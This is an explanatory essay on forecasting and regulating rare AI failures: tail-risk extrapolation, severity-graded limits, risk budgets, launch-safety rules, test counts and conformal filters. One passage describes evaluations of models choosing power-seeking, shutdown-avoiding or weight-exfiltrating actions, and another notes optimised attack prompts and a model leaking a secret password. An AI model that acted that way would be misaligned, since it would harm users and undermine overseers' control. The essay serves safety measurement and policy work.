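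Suppose 1 in 100 test queries has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and a straight line on this scale means it does so with every further tenfold increase in rarity. The forecast exponent for the top 1 in 10,000 queries is about −2.7, a probability of 0.2 percent. For the top 1 in 100,000 it is about −1.8, or 1.7 percent.

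Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of behaviour. The first was giving instructions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 topics, and the researchers measured how likely two Claude chat models and their base versions were to produce a particular harmful sentence or its key word. The second was choosing a misaligned action in multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or moving the model's weights or important information elsewhere. For these questions, they wrote 100,000 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that set a model up for a task.

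Most forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries, and the results were compared with sets of up to 90,000 queries, or up to 500,000 for aggregate risk. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The log-normal method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest.

| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
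|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous instructions: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous instructions: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The extreme-value method did much better than the log-normal one, but its error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. Its forecasts of worst-query risk for dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. If the 1.7 figure covers the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal method. Developers can use these forecasts as a warning that a failure is coming, but the forecasts are too rough to show that a system meets a numerical limit.

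In a smaller test that was closer to real misuse, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to 10,000 queries and checked whether each answer contained the key word. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly forecast whether at least one query would elicit the key word more than half the time.

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same population, which fails if attackers adapt to the model or people find new uses for it. It also relies on only ten data points, so its forecasts vary with the choice of test queries. The largest deployments in the experiments were about 1,000 times the size of the test sets, whereas companies handle billions of queries a day. The forecasts cover only how likely a behaviour is, so its severity must be assessed separately. System B's operator could learn of the risk from these forecasts only if some test queries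 already had a measurable chance of causing the disaster.

### How the forecasts have held up

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. The test was hard because the forecasts used only 44 prompts. An offensive first word is also a crude measure of harm.

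Schwarzer and Niekum explain that such forecasts can be too low if the true tail is heavier than the straight line implies, or if the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt that is much more dangerous than the rest. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 percent of prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Fitting the line more carefully does not help if the ordinary prompts carry no information about the attacks.

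They therefore trained models to fail more predictably, which cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. But a model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a version without safeguards, the forecast improved while the highest chance of leaking a secret password rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. Their main method blocks training updates that would make the forecast more accurate by raising a risk score.

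Better measurements of elicitation probability can also improve the forecasts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) alters a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as a hundredth of a case. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model, but it requires access to the model's weights, and the tests covered only small models and single questions.

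Angell and colleagues also asked five models the same 313 harmful questions 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once with its most likely words, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the questions. Over 10,000 random samples per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. Another model, Phi-4, had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering one question harmfully, but a 19 percent chance when the question was paraphrased. A model could therefore meet a per-query limit on one question and exceed it on a paraphrase, so testers need to cover the different ways people might ask.

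*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates the probability that an answer exceeds a stated severity. For example, a tester might take the prompts that produce the worst tenth of answers, search for similar prompts whose answers are at least as bad, and take the worst tenth again. Four such rounds reach answers as severe as the worst 1 in 10,000. The study needed as few as 200 evaluations, but it measured overlong and repetitive answers to artificial prompts. Its figures are useful for comparing models and do not predict how often real users will see these failures.

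### Limits that tighten with severity

A ban on any system that could cause a disaster, which a regulator worried about System B might propose, would forbid almost everything. Even a spelling checker could change a drug dose in a hospital record. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so even a very safe one may have some chance of giving a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues put that chance at about 5 in a trillion for one question to Phi-4, and a limit of zero would still rule out the model.

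Weighting the worst case by its probability does not fully solve the problem. Nobody can check a probability of one in a trillion, so anyone who imagines a bad enough outcome can raise any product's expected harm above the limit. Refusing to use a system can also have remote worst cases. For example, a hospital that rejects a diagnostic tool might miss the first cases of an epidemic.

Regulators can instead allow severe failures only at very low probabilities, with lower limits for more severe failures. For example, suppose the probability of harm of at least s units may not exceed 0.001 × s^(−4/3). Every thousandfold increase in severity then cuts the permitted probability by a factor of 10,000.

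| Harm of at least | Highest permitted probability | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000, passes | 1 in a billion, passes |
| 1,000 units | 1 in 10 million | 0, passes | 1 in a billion, passes |
| 1,000,000 units | 1 in 100 billion | 0, passes | 1 in a billion, fails |

This rule rejects System B but would accept a 5-in-a-trillion chance of a million-unit disaster. It rejects System B because the permitted probability falls faster than severity rises. If the permitted probability fell only in proportion to the rise in severity, the limit for a million-unit disaster would be 1 in a billion, and System B would pass.

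The steeper curve also keeps expected harm finite when severity has a heavy tail. Expected harm is the area under the curve that plots the probability of at least s units of harm against s. If every failure does at least 1 unit of harm, the rule limits that area to 0.001 + 0.003 = 0.004, even if severity has no upper limit. Under the proportional rule, the area could be infinite.

Engineers already use related limits. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* cites Safety Integrity Levels, which set target probabilities for dangerous failures. US rules for rocket launches limit the consequences of foreseeable failures as well as expected casualties. To set similar limits, AI developers would first need a credible scale of severity. Of the 210 AI safety benchmarks reviewed in the paper, 79 percent rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity,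 and only 14 of those have a principled basis for the levels.

A developer could not show that a disaster has a probability of only 1 in 100 billion by pointing to a clean record. The developer would have to argue from the system's design, for instance by showing that the system has no access to the equipment it would need to cause the disaster.

A steep limit can also reject a system that does less expected harm than one it accepts. If System B failed once in 50 billion uses, its expected harm would be a fiftieth of System A's, yet it would still fail the million-unit limit. Someone who thinks a disaster is no worse than a million small accidents with the same total harm would consider the rejection a mistake. It is easier to defend if the disaster is irreversible, or if its severity is so uncertain that the expected harm calculation is unreliable.

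The regulator must still decide whether each limit applies to the average or to every deployment. Letting safe deployments offset harmful ones may be acceptable for small, repairable harms, which an operator can count and correct, but it is much harder to accept for an irreversible disaster.

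## How risks permitted one at a time add up

A limit on each deployment stops safe deployments from offsetting a dangerous one, but it does not limit the number of deployments, so their total risk can keep growing even while every one meets the standard. In this section, a deployment means one use of an AI system or, for spaceflight, one launch.

Suppose N deployments each have the same probability, p, of a serious failure, and the failures are independent. All N avoid failure with probability (1 − p)^N, so the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure, is

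1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of a million deployments independently has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent. The expected number of failures is a million times one in a million, or 1. This is higher than 0.63 because more than one deployment may fail. The chance of no failures is 37 percent, the chance of exactly one is also 37 percent, and the chance of two or more is 26 percent.

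| Deployments, each with a one-in-a-million risk | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

A standard that limits the average risk per deployment also lets the total permitted risk grow with the number of deployments. To prevent this, a regulator has to limit the total itself, for example by capping expected harm per year.

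### Risk budgets

A risk budget sets a limit on total risk and divides it among deployments. Suppose the chance of any serious failure in a million deployments must stay below 1 in 1,000. If each deployment has the same independent chance p of serious failure, solving 1 − (1 − p)^1,000,000 = 0.001 gives a p of about 1 in a billion. A limit of 1 in a million per deployment would be a thousand times too loose.

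Dividing 1 in 1,000 by a million gives almost the same answer. This shortcut is safe because the chance of at least one failure is never greater than the sum of the separate chances, even if the failures are not independent. But the regulator has to know the number of deployments in advance. If there are twice as many as planned, the total permitted risk doubles.

No fixed allowance works for an unlimited series, because (1 − p)^N approaches zero as N grows, however small p is. The allowances have to shrink fast enough to keep their total bounded. If deployment number i may have a risk of 1/(1,000 × i), the total after a million deployments is about 14 in 1,000 and keeps growing without limit. If the allowance is 1/(1,000 × i × (i + 1)), the total never reaches 1 in 1,000, because the first n allowances add up to (1/1,000) × (1 − 1/(n + 1)).

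That second schedule allows a risk of 1 in 2,000 at the first deployment, about 1 in a billion at the thousandth and 1 in a quadrillion at the millionth. Nobody could show that a system meets the last figure. It is also hard to see why the millionth user should get a system hundreds of billions of times safer than the first user's.

A more practical risk budget would renew every year. The risk would still add up, since a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure each year becomes a 63 percent chance of at least one failure over a thousand years. But the total would grow with the number of years rather than the number of uses, which makes a large difference for a system used billions of times a day.

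In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose an AI system that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own. A guardrail withholds any answer whose release would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by a set amount or more. (If the probability of harm is q, its log-odds are the logarithm of q/(1 − q).) They set a separate limit for the full series of answers across a deployment, because many answers that each pass the guardrail could together have a larger effect.

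The combined effect of many answers could be very large. Suppose a harm has a one-in-a-million chance of happening if the system gives no answers, and each answer adds 0.1 to the log-odds of that harm. One answer raises the chance to only 1.1 in a million, but 100 answers raise it to about 2 percent if their effects on the log-odds add up.

Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing the overall limit by giving each answer a fixed allowance or by using an "online risk budget", which keeps a running total. Either way, the developer must first work out how the separate increases in risk combine.

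A running account of risk wastes less of the budget than equal shares do. Suppose a system has a total risk budget of 1 in 1,000 for a million answers. Equal shares would limit each answer to a risk of one in a billion. If 999,000 of the answers have a risk of one in a trillion each, they use about a thousandth of the budget, and a running account lets the other 1,000 have a risk of almost one in a million each. But because low-risk answers can offset high-risk ones, one deployment could use up the whole budget, as it could under a limit on the mean, unless it also had a limit of its own.

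### Copies that share a fault

The accumulation formula assumes independent failures, but copies of one AI model can all fail together, like the fund-managing agents in the earlier example. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure this year. The table compares three ways they might fail.

| How the copies fail | Expected failures | Chance of at least one | Mean number of failures if any occur |
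|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | 63% | 1.6 |
| A 1% chance of a flaw that makes each copy fail with 10% probability | 1 | 1% | 100 |
| A 0.1% chance of a flaw that makes every copy fail | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

When copies share a flaw, the formula greatly overstates the chance of at least one failure and does not show that hundreds may fail together. A regulator who limited only that chance would prefer the flaw that makes every copy fail, because it has just a 0.1 percent chance of causing any failure. A limit on expected failures would not distinguish the three cases, so the regulator also has to consider how much harm would result if something went wrong.

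Assuming that errors are independent can also make a disaster look impossible. Bengio and colleagues consider a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users before a particular large-scale harm occurred. If each error has a 1 in 100 chance and the errors are independent, the chance of all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They describe this calculation as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. If a single blind spot caused every error, the chance would be 1 in 100.

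### The US limits for rocket launches

Rocket regulators have long set limits for each launch, and their rules include a test of what happens after a failure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches in the United States under rules called Part 450. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria* for these launches measure risk in casualties, meaning people seriously injured or killed.

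Each launch may cause at most 0.0001 expected casualties among the public. This limit covers the combined risk from falling debris, toxic releases and distant blast effects. It excludes people in aircraft, who have a separate limit, and workers at neighbouring sites, who have looser limits. No member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty.

A launch can meet either the collective or the individual limit while exceeding the other. If one person faced a 1 in 10,000 risk and nobody else faced any, the launch would meet the collective limit but exceed the individual one by a factor of 100. If a million people each faced a risk of one in a billion, the launch would be well within the individual limit, but the expected number of casualties would be 1 in 1,000, ten times the collective limit.

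Both limits take account of how likely the rocket is to fail, so a very reliable rocket could meet them even if a failure would injure many people. The rules therefore also require protection against "high consequence" events. The FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) explains how to measure them by conditional expected casualties, the average number of casualties if a given failure happens:

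conditional expected casualties = expected casualties from the failure / probability of the failure.

Suppose an engine failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening and would cause 0.5 casualties on average. It adds 0.00005 to the launch's expected casualties, which is half the collective limit. But its conditional expected casualties, which assume the failure happens, are 0.5, or 500 times the threshold of 0.001. Making the engine ten times more reliable would reduce expected casualties but leave the conditional figure at 0.5.

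A launch that exceeds the threshold can still go ahead if the operator uses a system that ends the flight when the rocket goes off course, or convinces the FAA that the rocket has a good enough record of reliability. If a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 conditional expected casualties, the flight-ending system has to meet stricter requirements.

Averaging can also hide danger in the conditional test. If a failure in one second of flight would cause 0.0002 casualties and an equally likely failure in the next second would cause 0.0016, the mean is 0.0009, which is below the threshold even though the second figure is above it. The FAA therefore recommends testing each kind of failure in intervals of one second or less, with at least 300 simulated failures per interval. Operators must consider every failure that a methodical assessment of the rocket can identify, however improbable.

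A similar test for AI would estimate how much harm all copies of a model could do before someone stopped them, assuming the model had a particular flaw. In the example of 1,000 copies, the test would distinguish a flaw that makes all 1,000 fail from independent failures that usually affect one or two.

### Yearly totals

If 200 launches a year all reached the collective limit, they would cause

200 × 1/10,000 = 0.02

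expected casualties a year, or one every 50 years on average. With 2,000 launches, the average would be one every five years. The individual limit accumulates too. A person who stood in the most exposed place for all 200 launches could face a 1 in 5,000 chance of becoming a casualty that year.

The safety criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations do not cap either risk per year. The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023), an advisory standard for US military and NASA launch sites, does include a yearly figure. It has the same collective limit of 1 in 10,000 per mission, but if a site measures annual risk, the public's total risk should also not exceed 0.003 expected casualties a year. Thirty launches at the per-mission limit would bring a site to that yearly figure, and 200 would bring it to almost seven times as much.

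The yearly figure is a recommendation, and a site needs no waiver to exceed it, but the Range Commanders Council tells sites to review periodically whether their activities are consistent with its annual criteria. The Council also accepts a yearly limit in place of a limit per mission, but only for frequent operations whose individual risks are about a hundredth of the usual limits, so no single mission is likely to use up much of the yearly total.

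Even a limit per launch may depend on an assumption about the number of launches. In *Public Risk Criteria and Rationale for Commercial Launch and Reentry*, Wilde (2014) presented recommendations from an international space-safety association. He defended a limit of 1 in 10,000 per mission partly by arguing that it would mean about one casualty in 50 years worldwide. That rate corresponds to 200 missions a year, each at the limit. If the number of missions grows tenfold, the limit per mission stays the same, but this argument for it no longer holds.

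The FAA adopted the 1 in 10,000 limit in 2016. Before that, most rockets had separate limits of 3 in 100,000 each for debris, toxic releases and blast, or 9 in 100,000 in total. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) justified the new limit mainly on the grounds that the Air Force and NASA had adopted it after long experience. The agency rejected a request from the rocket company Blue Origin for a limit ten times higher. It did not add a yearly cap, but it planned to review the limit periodically, based on factors including the number of launches, their benefits and their safety record.

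The 2016 rule also rounded risk estimates to one significant figure, so a launch with 1.49 in 10,000 expected casualties would pass. The consulting firm ACTA objected that this effectively raised the limit by half. The FAA replied that the estimates were too uncertain for the difference to mean anything. For one Delta II mission, for example, one accepted method put the rocket's chance of failure at under 2 percent and another put it at over 4 percent. But if a method underestimates a rocket's failure rate by half, it does so for every launch of that rocket, so the error does not cancel out over many launches.

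The total also depends on what counts as one event. The FAA once refused to set separate limits for a spacecraft's launch and its return to Earth, because a mission could then carry twice the risk (Federal Register, 2014). In 2010 it gave SpaceX a waiver for a mission whose combined debris risk was 4.7 in 100,000, over the limit of 3 in 100,000. The agency reasoned that launch and return were separate events because SpaceX would check the spacecraft's condition before deciding to bring it back, and that each was within the limit. Since 2016, launch and return from orbit have had separate limits of 1 in 10,000, so a mission can carry a total risk of 2 in 10,000.

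Suborbital flights still have one risk limit for the whole flight, since a rocket that does not reach orbit must come down. In 2024, according to the Federal Register, SpaceX asked for a limit of 2 in 10,000 for near-orbital flights of its Starship rocket, made up of 1 in 10,000 each for launch and return. An AI developer could likewise double its permitted risk by splitting one task into two deployments. The FAA's reasoning suggests that such a split is legitimate only if someone can check the system and call off the second deployment.

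More recently, the FAA has considered an annual risk budget for the whole launch industry. The FAA's *Launch and Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (2026), by an advisory committee of industry and government members, describes the agency's idea. The budget would be set according to the industry's value to the country compared with other kinds of transport. Each mission would also have its own limit, which would depend on the rocket's capability, such as the mass it can carry to orbit. Some members were interested, but the committee did not agree on any approach.

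The committee instead asked the FAA to consider raising the per-launch limits, arguing that they are more than 15 years old and that operators must now also count risks to ships toward the same totals. It also wanted to replace the threshold for conditional expected casualties, a measure it said is almost impossible to calculate for spacecraft returning over land. Operators would have to show that the risk of a high-consequence event is "extremely remote" or take precautions proportionate to that risk. The first option would bring the probability of failure back into a test that the FAA designed to exclude it.

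### Whether the total may grow with the benefits

A limit per launch with no yearly cap makes sense if every launch brings its own benefit. If the benefit of one launch justifies 0.0001 expected casualties, 200 equally useful launches justify 0.02. A yearly cap of 0.02 would forbid the 201st launch even if it were as safe and useful as the first. Likewise, if each of a million uses of an AI system brings benefits worth twice its expected harm, the whole series does too, even with a 63 percent chance of at least one serious failure.

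But Part 450 does not make the permitted risk depend on the benefit. Its collective limit is the same for a weather satellite and a publicity stunt, and the same for the first communications satellite and the thousandth, which may be worth less. Limits based on capability would partly fix this. A rocket that carries 100 tonnes with 2 expected casualties per 10,000 launches would break the current limit. Ten rockets that each carry 10 tonnes with 1 expected casualty per 10,000 launches would all meet it, although together they would carry the same cargo with five times the risk.

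Who gets the benefits also matters. Wilde expected the public to worry about launch risks partly because the benefits would seem to go to a few people. We cannot settle whether those benefits can justify a risk to everyone else by adding up the totals, because that is a moral question.

The argument from benefits also compares launching only with not launching, but the operator may have a safer way to launch. The Range Commanders Council's policy is that no hazard is acceptable if a safer approach would achieve the same objectives. As launches become more frequent, more safety measures become worth their cost. Suppose a design change costs $1 million and halves the risk of a rocket that flies at the risk limit, and preventing a casualty is worth $10 million. For one launch, the change prevents 0.00005 expected casualties, which is worth $500. Over 2,000 launches, it prevents 0.1 expected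 casualties, which is worth $1 million, so with any more launches the benefit exceeds the cost.

The case for tightening limits as use grows is even stronger for AI, because a developer can fix a model once and update every copy. A developer whose model has a billion uses a year should accept only a much lower risk per use than one whose model has a thousand, even if each use is equally valuable. Total risk can still rise with use, but it should rise more slowly than the number of uses.

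Benefits are least able to justify a growing total risk when one failure could end the series of uses. After a rocket accident that injures someone, later launches can still be useful. An AI failure that society could not recover from would also destroy the benefits of every later deployment, including those that a safer system could have provided after a delay. Counting those lost benefits raises the expected harm of each use, but a fixed limit per use would still allow the failure to become almost certain over a long enough series. A regulator who wants society to survive the whole series has to limit the total risk.

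## What evidence can show that either standard is met

In this section, a deployment means one use of a system, such as one answer or one action. If a developer tests a system many times without a failure, the results put an upper limit on how often it could plausibly fail, but they don't show that it never fails. The limit depends on the number of tests.

### Testing before release

Suppose each of n tests has the same independent probability p of ending in failure. All n succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were high enough to make that probability less than 5 percent, a clean record would be surprising, so the developer can rule out such values with 95 percent confidence. The highest value left satisfies

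(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A developer needs about 300 clean tests to bound the failure rate at 1 percent and about 3 million to bound it at one in a million.

For an averaged standard, 3 million tests are enough even if some kinds of use are much riskier than others, as long as the developer draws the tests at random from real use. Each test then has the mean probability of failing, which is what the standard limits.

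A per-deployment standard needs far more evidence. Suppose people use the system in 1,000 contexts, each a combination of a task and a type of user. To bound the failure rate at one in a million in every context, the developer needs 3 million tests without a failure in each, or 3 billion in total. If the developer instead spreads 3 million tests evenly across the contexts, each gets 3,000, which bounds its failure rate at only one in 1,000. Even 3 billion tests bound only the average failure rate within each context, and a context may still include a few dangerous cases.

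| Claim, at 95 percent confidence | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Overall rate is below one in a million, with no failures in testing | 3 million |
| Overall rate is below one in a million, with one failure in testing | 4.7 million |
| Rate is below one in a million in each of 1,000 contexts, taken separately | 3 billion |
| Rate is below one in a million in all 1,000 contexts at once | 9.9 billion |

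At one cent per test, 3 million tests cost $30,000 and 3 billion cost $30 million. Judging the results may be harder than paying for the tests. If an automated judge wrongly reports a failure once in 10,000 tests, it will raise about 300 false alarms in 3 million tests of a system that never fails, and people will have to check every one.

The system also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate were exactly 1 in a million, it would get through 3 million tests without a failure only 5 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 28 million.

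The bound applies only to the version the developer tested and the mix of uses in the tests. Forecasts that extrapolate from the riskiest test queries need fewer tests but can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### A proposed safety certificate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying AI systems in two stages. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of conditions the certificate covers. The developer then tests the system and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. If the bound is no higher than δ, the system passes. Levy and Perl argue that the EU's AI Act and other major frameworks require developers to control risk without stating how much risk is acceptable.

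Their example system is the camera software for a car's automatic emergency brakes. The tester takes a photo of a pedestrian, makes many slightly altered copies and records the software's confidence in its leading wrong answer for each copy. If these values follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the tester can estimate how often the software would choose the wrong answer, even if it never did so in the sample. The tester repeats this for many photos, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

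The certificate uses an averaged standard. If Pᵢ is the probability of failure under condition i, such as glare or a scratched lens, and ωᵢ is how often the car encounters that condition, the system passes if

ω₁P₁ + ω₂P₂ + … + ωₖPₖ ≤ δ.

Suppose the limit δ is one failure per billion hours of driving, and the lens is scratched in one hour out of 10,000. The software could fail once in every 100,000 hours with a scratched lens and still meet the limit, provided it never failed under other conditions. Anyone in front of a car with a scratched lens would then face a failure rate 10,000 times the limit. Levy and Perl suggest giving each condition its own share of the total, which would let a regulator set a stricter limit for scratched lenses.

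They take the limit of one in a billion per hour from aviation, but they report no results from a real braking system and do not calculate how many tests the limit would require. They propose to set the margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample mean is likely to be from the true mean. For a margin of one in a billion at 99 percent confidence, it requires

ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

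photos. A developer who simply counted failures and found none would need about 4.6 billion. Hoeffding's inequality is so much more demanding because it allows for far more variation than rare failures produce.

The normal distribution is another weak point. Levy and Perl describe a test of a language model with random typing errors. The estimated share of unaffected answers was 94.44 percent, and the true share was 94.61 percent. That is a good estimate for most purposes, but the gap of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times a limit of one in a billion. They also warn that random sampling can miss a narrow set of inputs on which the system fails badly. The proposal would make regulators publicly state an acceptable failure rate. Its tests could check a limit of 1 in 100 but are far from being able to check one in a billion.

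### Counting harm after release

Once a system is in use, its failures provide evidence too, but counting them doesn't give the failure rate. Santoro (2026) explains in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that if reports of AI harm double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be detecting or reporting more of the failures, or use may have doubled. To tell these apart, a regulator needs a denominator, the number of occasions when harm could have occurred.

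Self-driving cars are the main exception, because regulators can count both crashes and miles. Employers, by contrast, do not have to disclose how many hiring decisions AI influences, so nobody can calculate a rate of discrimination per decision. Hospitals record adverse events, but Santoro identifies three possible denominators for a rate: AI model outputs, decisions in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and patient encounters in which an AI system is active.

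The choice of denominator can decide whether a hospital meets a limit. Suppose 10 patients come to harm in a year with 20,000 AI-assisted hospital stays, 100,000 AI-assisted decisions and 4 million model outputs. The rate is 1 in 2,000 per stay, 1 in 10,000 per decision and 1 in 400,000 per output. Only the rate per output meets a limit of 1 in 100,000. None of these rates shows whether AI caused the harm. That would require a comparison with patients treated without AI.

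Santoro also wants separate rates by race, gender, insurance status and type of treatment. A per-deployment standard needs at least that much detail. To calculate these rates, the hospital must count both uses and harms for each group.

A low rate can still mean a large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of distress in a given week. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million.

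| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These people may be in distress, but that does not mean ChatGPT harmed them. Some show more than one sign, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. Suppose ChatGPT gave a dangerous answer to 1 in 1,000 of the people with signs of suicidal planning. That would be 1,200 people a week, but only 1.5 per million weekly users. ChatGPT would easily meet an averaged limit of 1 in 100,000 users, even though the rate among the people most at risk would be 100 times that limit.

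OpenAI's other figures do not show how often the model gives dangerous answers in ordinary use. In an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent for the previous version. The company chose these conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the 9 percent that failed is not the failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI estimates that undesired answers in ordinary conversations about self-harm and suicide fell by 65 percent, but it does not give the rate before or after.

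Rare events are also hard to count. Suppose 1 in 10,000 users is in crisis, and a detector finds 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. Among 10 million users, it flags 900 people in crisis and about 10,000 who are not. Counting the flags would overestimate the number of people in crisis by a factor of about eleven. Human review can only partly correct this, because the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with each other just 71 to 77 percent of the time.

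### Choosing a cut-off from past cases

A developer can adjust a system until past data support a limit on harm, instead of measuring a finished system. Conformal methods do this without assuming any particular distribution for the data. Suppose a filter gives every proposed answer a risk score and withholds answers that score above a cut-off. The developer runs the filter on n past cases, called calibration examples, and calculates how much harm it would have let through at each cut-off.

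Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for choosing the cut-off. Let λ be the strictness of the filter, R(λ) the mean harm in the n past cases at that strictness, and B the most harm that one case can do. The developer chooses the smallest λ for which

(n / (n + 1)) × R(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected harm in the next case is then at most α. The guarantee requires the past and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning every order of the cases is equally likely. It fails if users start asking new kinds of questions or attackers learn to get past the filter.

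Suppose the developer has 99 calibration examples, the limit is 1 percent and each harmful answer counts as 1. Multiplying the formula by n + 1 = 100 gives

total harm in the 99 examples + 1 ≤ 1.

The filter must therefore be strict enough to stop every harmful answer in the calibration set. With 98 examples, even stopping every harmful answer would not meet the 1 percent limit, because 1/99 is more than 1 percent. With 999 examples, the filter could let through nine harmful answers and still meet the limit. For a limit of one in a million, the developer would need at least 999,999 examples.

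The extra 1 in the formula counts the next case as harmful. If the 99 past cases and the next one together contain at most one harmful release, and each of the 100 is equally likely to come last, the chance that the last one is harmful is at most 1 percent.

Conformal risk control's 1 percent limit holds only on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected, so it does not conflict with the rule of three, under which 99 clean tests bound the failure rate at about 3 percent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the expected value is taken over both the calibration data and the next case. If many developers use conformal risk control with 99 examples each, some will choose a cut-off that is too loose. When the risk scores are finely graded and harmful answers are common enough, 37 percent of developers end up with a true rate above 1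 percent, and 5 percent end up above 3 percent. A developer who wants 95 percent confidence in one particular filter can therefore claim only the rule of three's bound of about 3 percent.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on software that outlines polyps in medical images. They allowed the software to miss 10 percent of polyp pixels on average and used 1,000 images for calibration. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed 9.87 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it must have missed more than 10 percent in many of the splits.

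The basic rule also requires that a stricter filter never increases harm in any individual case. A chatbot can violate this condition, because a stricter filter might withhold advice that a person in crisis needs. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee can then fail completely. They fix this by counting the harm at each setting as the largest harm at that setting or any stricter one, which restores the guarantee but can make the filter far too cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead requires stability, meaning roughly that adding one example should hardly change the chosen setting.

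### Conformal limits for AI agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to AI agents that operate a phone. One model scores the risk of each tap, swipe or typed entry before the agent carries it out. If the score is above a cut-off, a second model decides whether to stop, reconsider or ask the user to confirm.

Feng and colleagues write that a user who sets the limit at 1 percent can expect at most 1 percent of the agent's autonomous actions to be harmful on average. Their formula guarantees less, because it divides the number of harmful actions by the number of all proposed actions, including those that CORA blocks. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and carries out 500, of which 10 are harmful, it meets the 1 percent limit even though 2 percent of its autonomous actions were harmful. The formula also counts all harmful actions equally, whether the agent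 changes a ringtone or sends money to a stranger.

On 150 phone tasks designed to be dangerous, CORA had a harm rate of 4.4 percent, slightly higher than the 3.6 percent for AutoGLM, an agent with no added safeguards. But CORA responded correctly to 80 percent of the tasks, and AutoGLM to 44 percent. CORA's rate of unnecessary intervention was 19 percent on the dangerous tasks and 0.4 percent on a matching set of ordinary tasks.

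The same rule can decide which of two models should answer. In *Conformal Arbitrage*, Overman and Bayati (2025) use a helpful model when it scores one answer above the others by a set margin. Otherwise, a more cautious model or a human expert chooses among the helpful model's leading answers. They set the margin using a few hundred past cases, and the resulting limit again applies only to the average.

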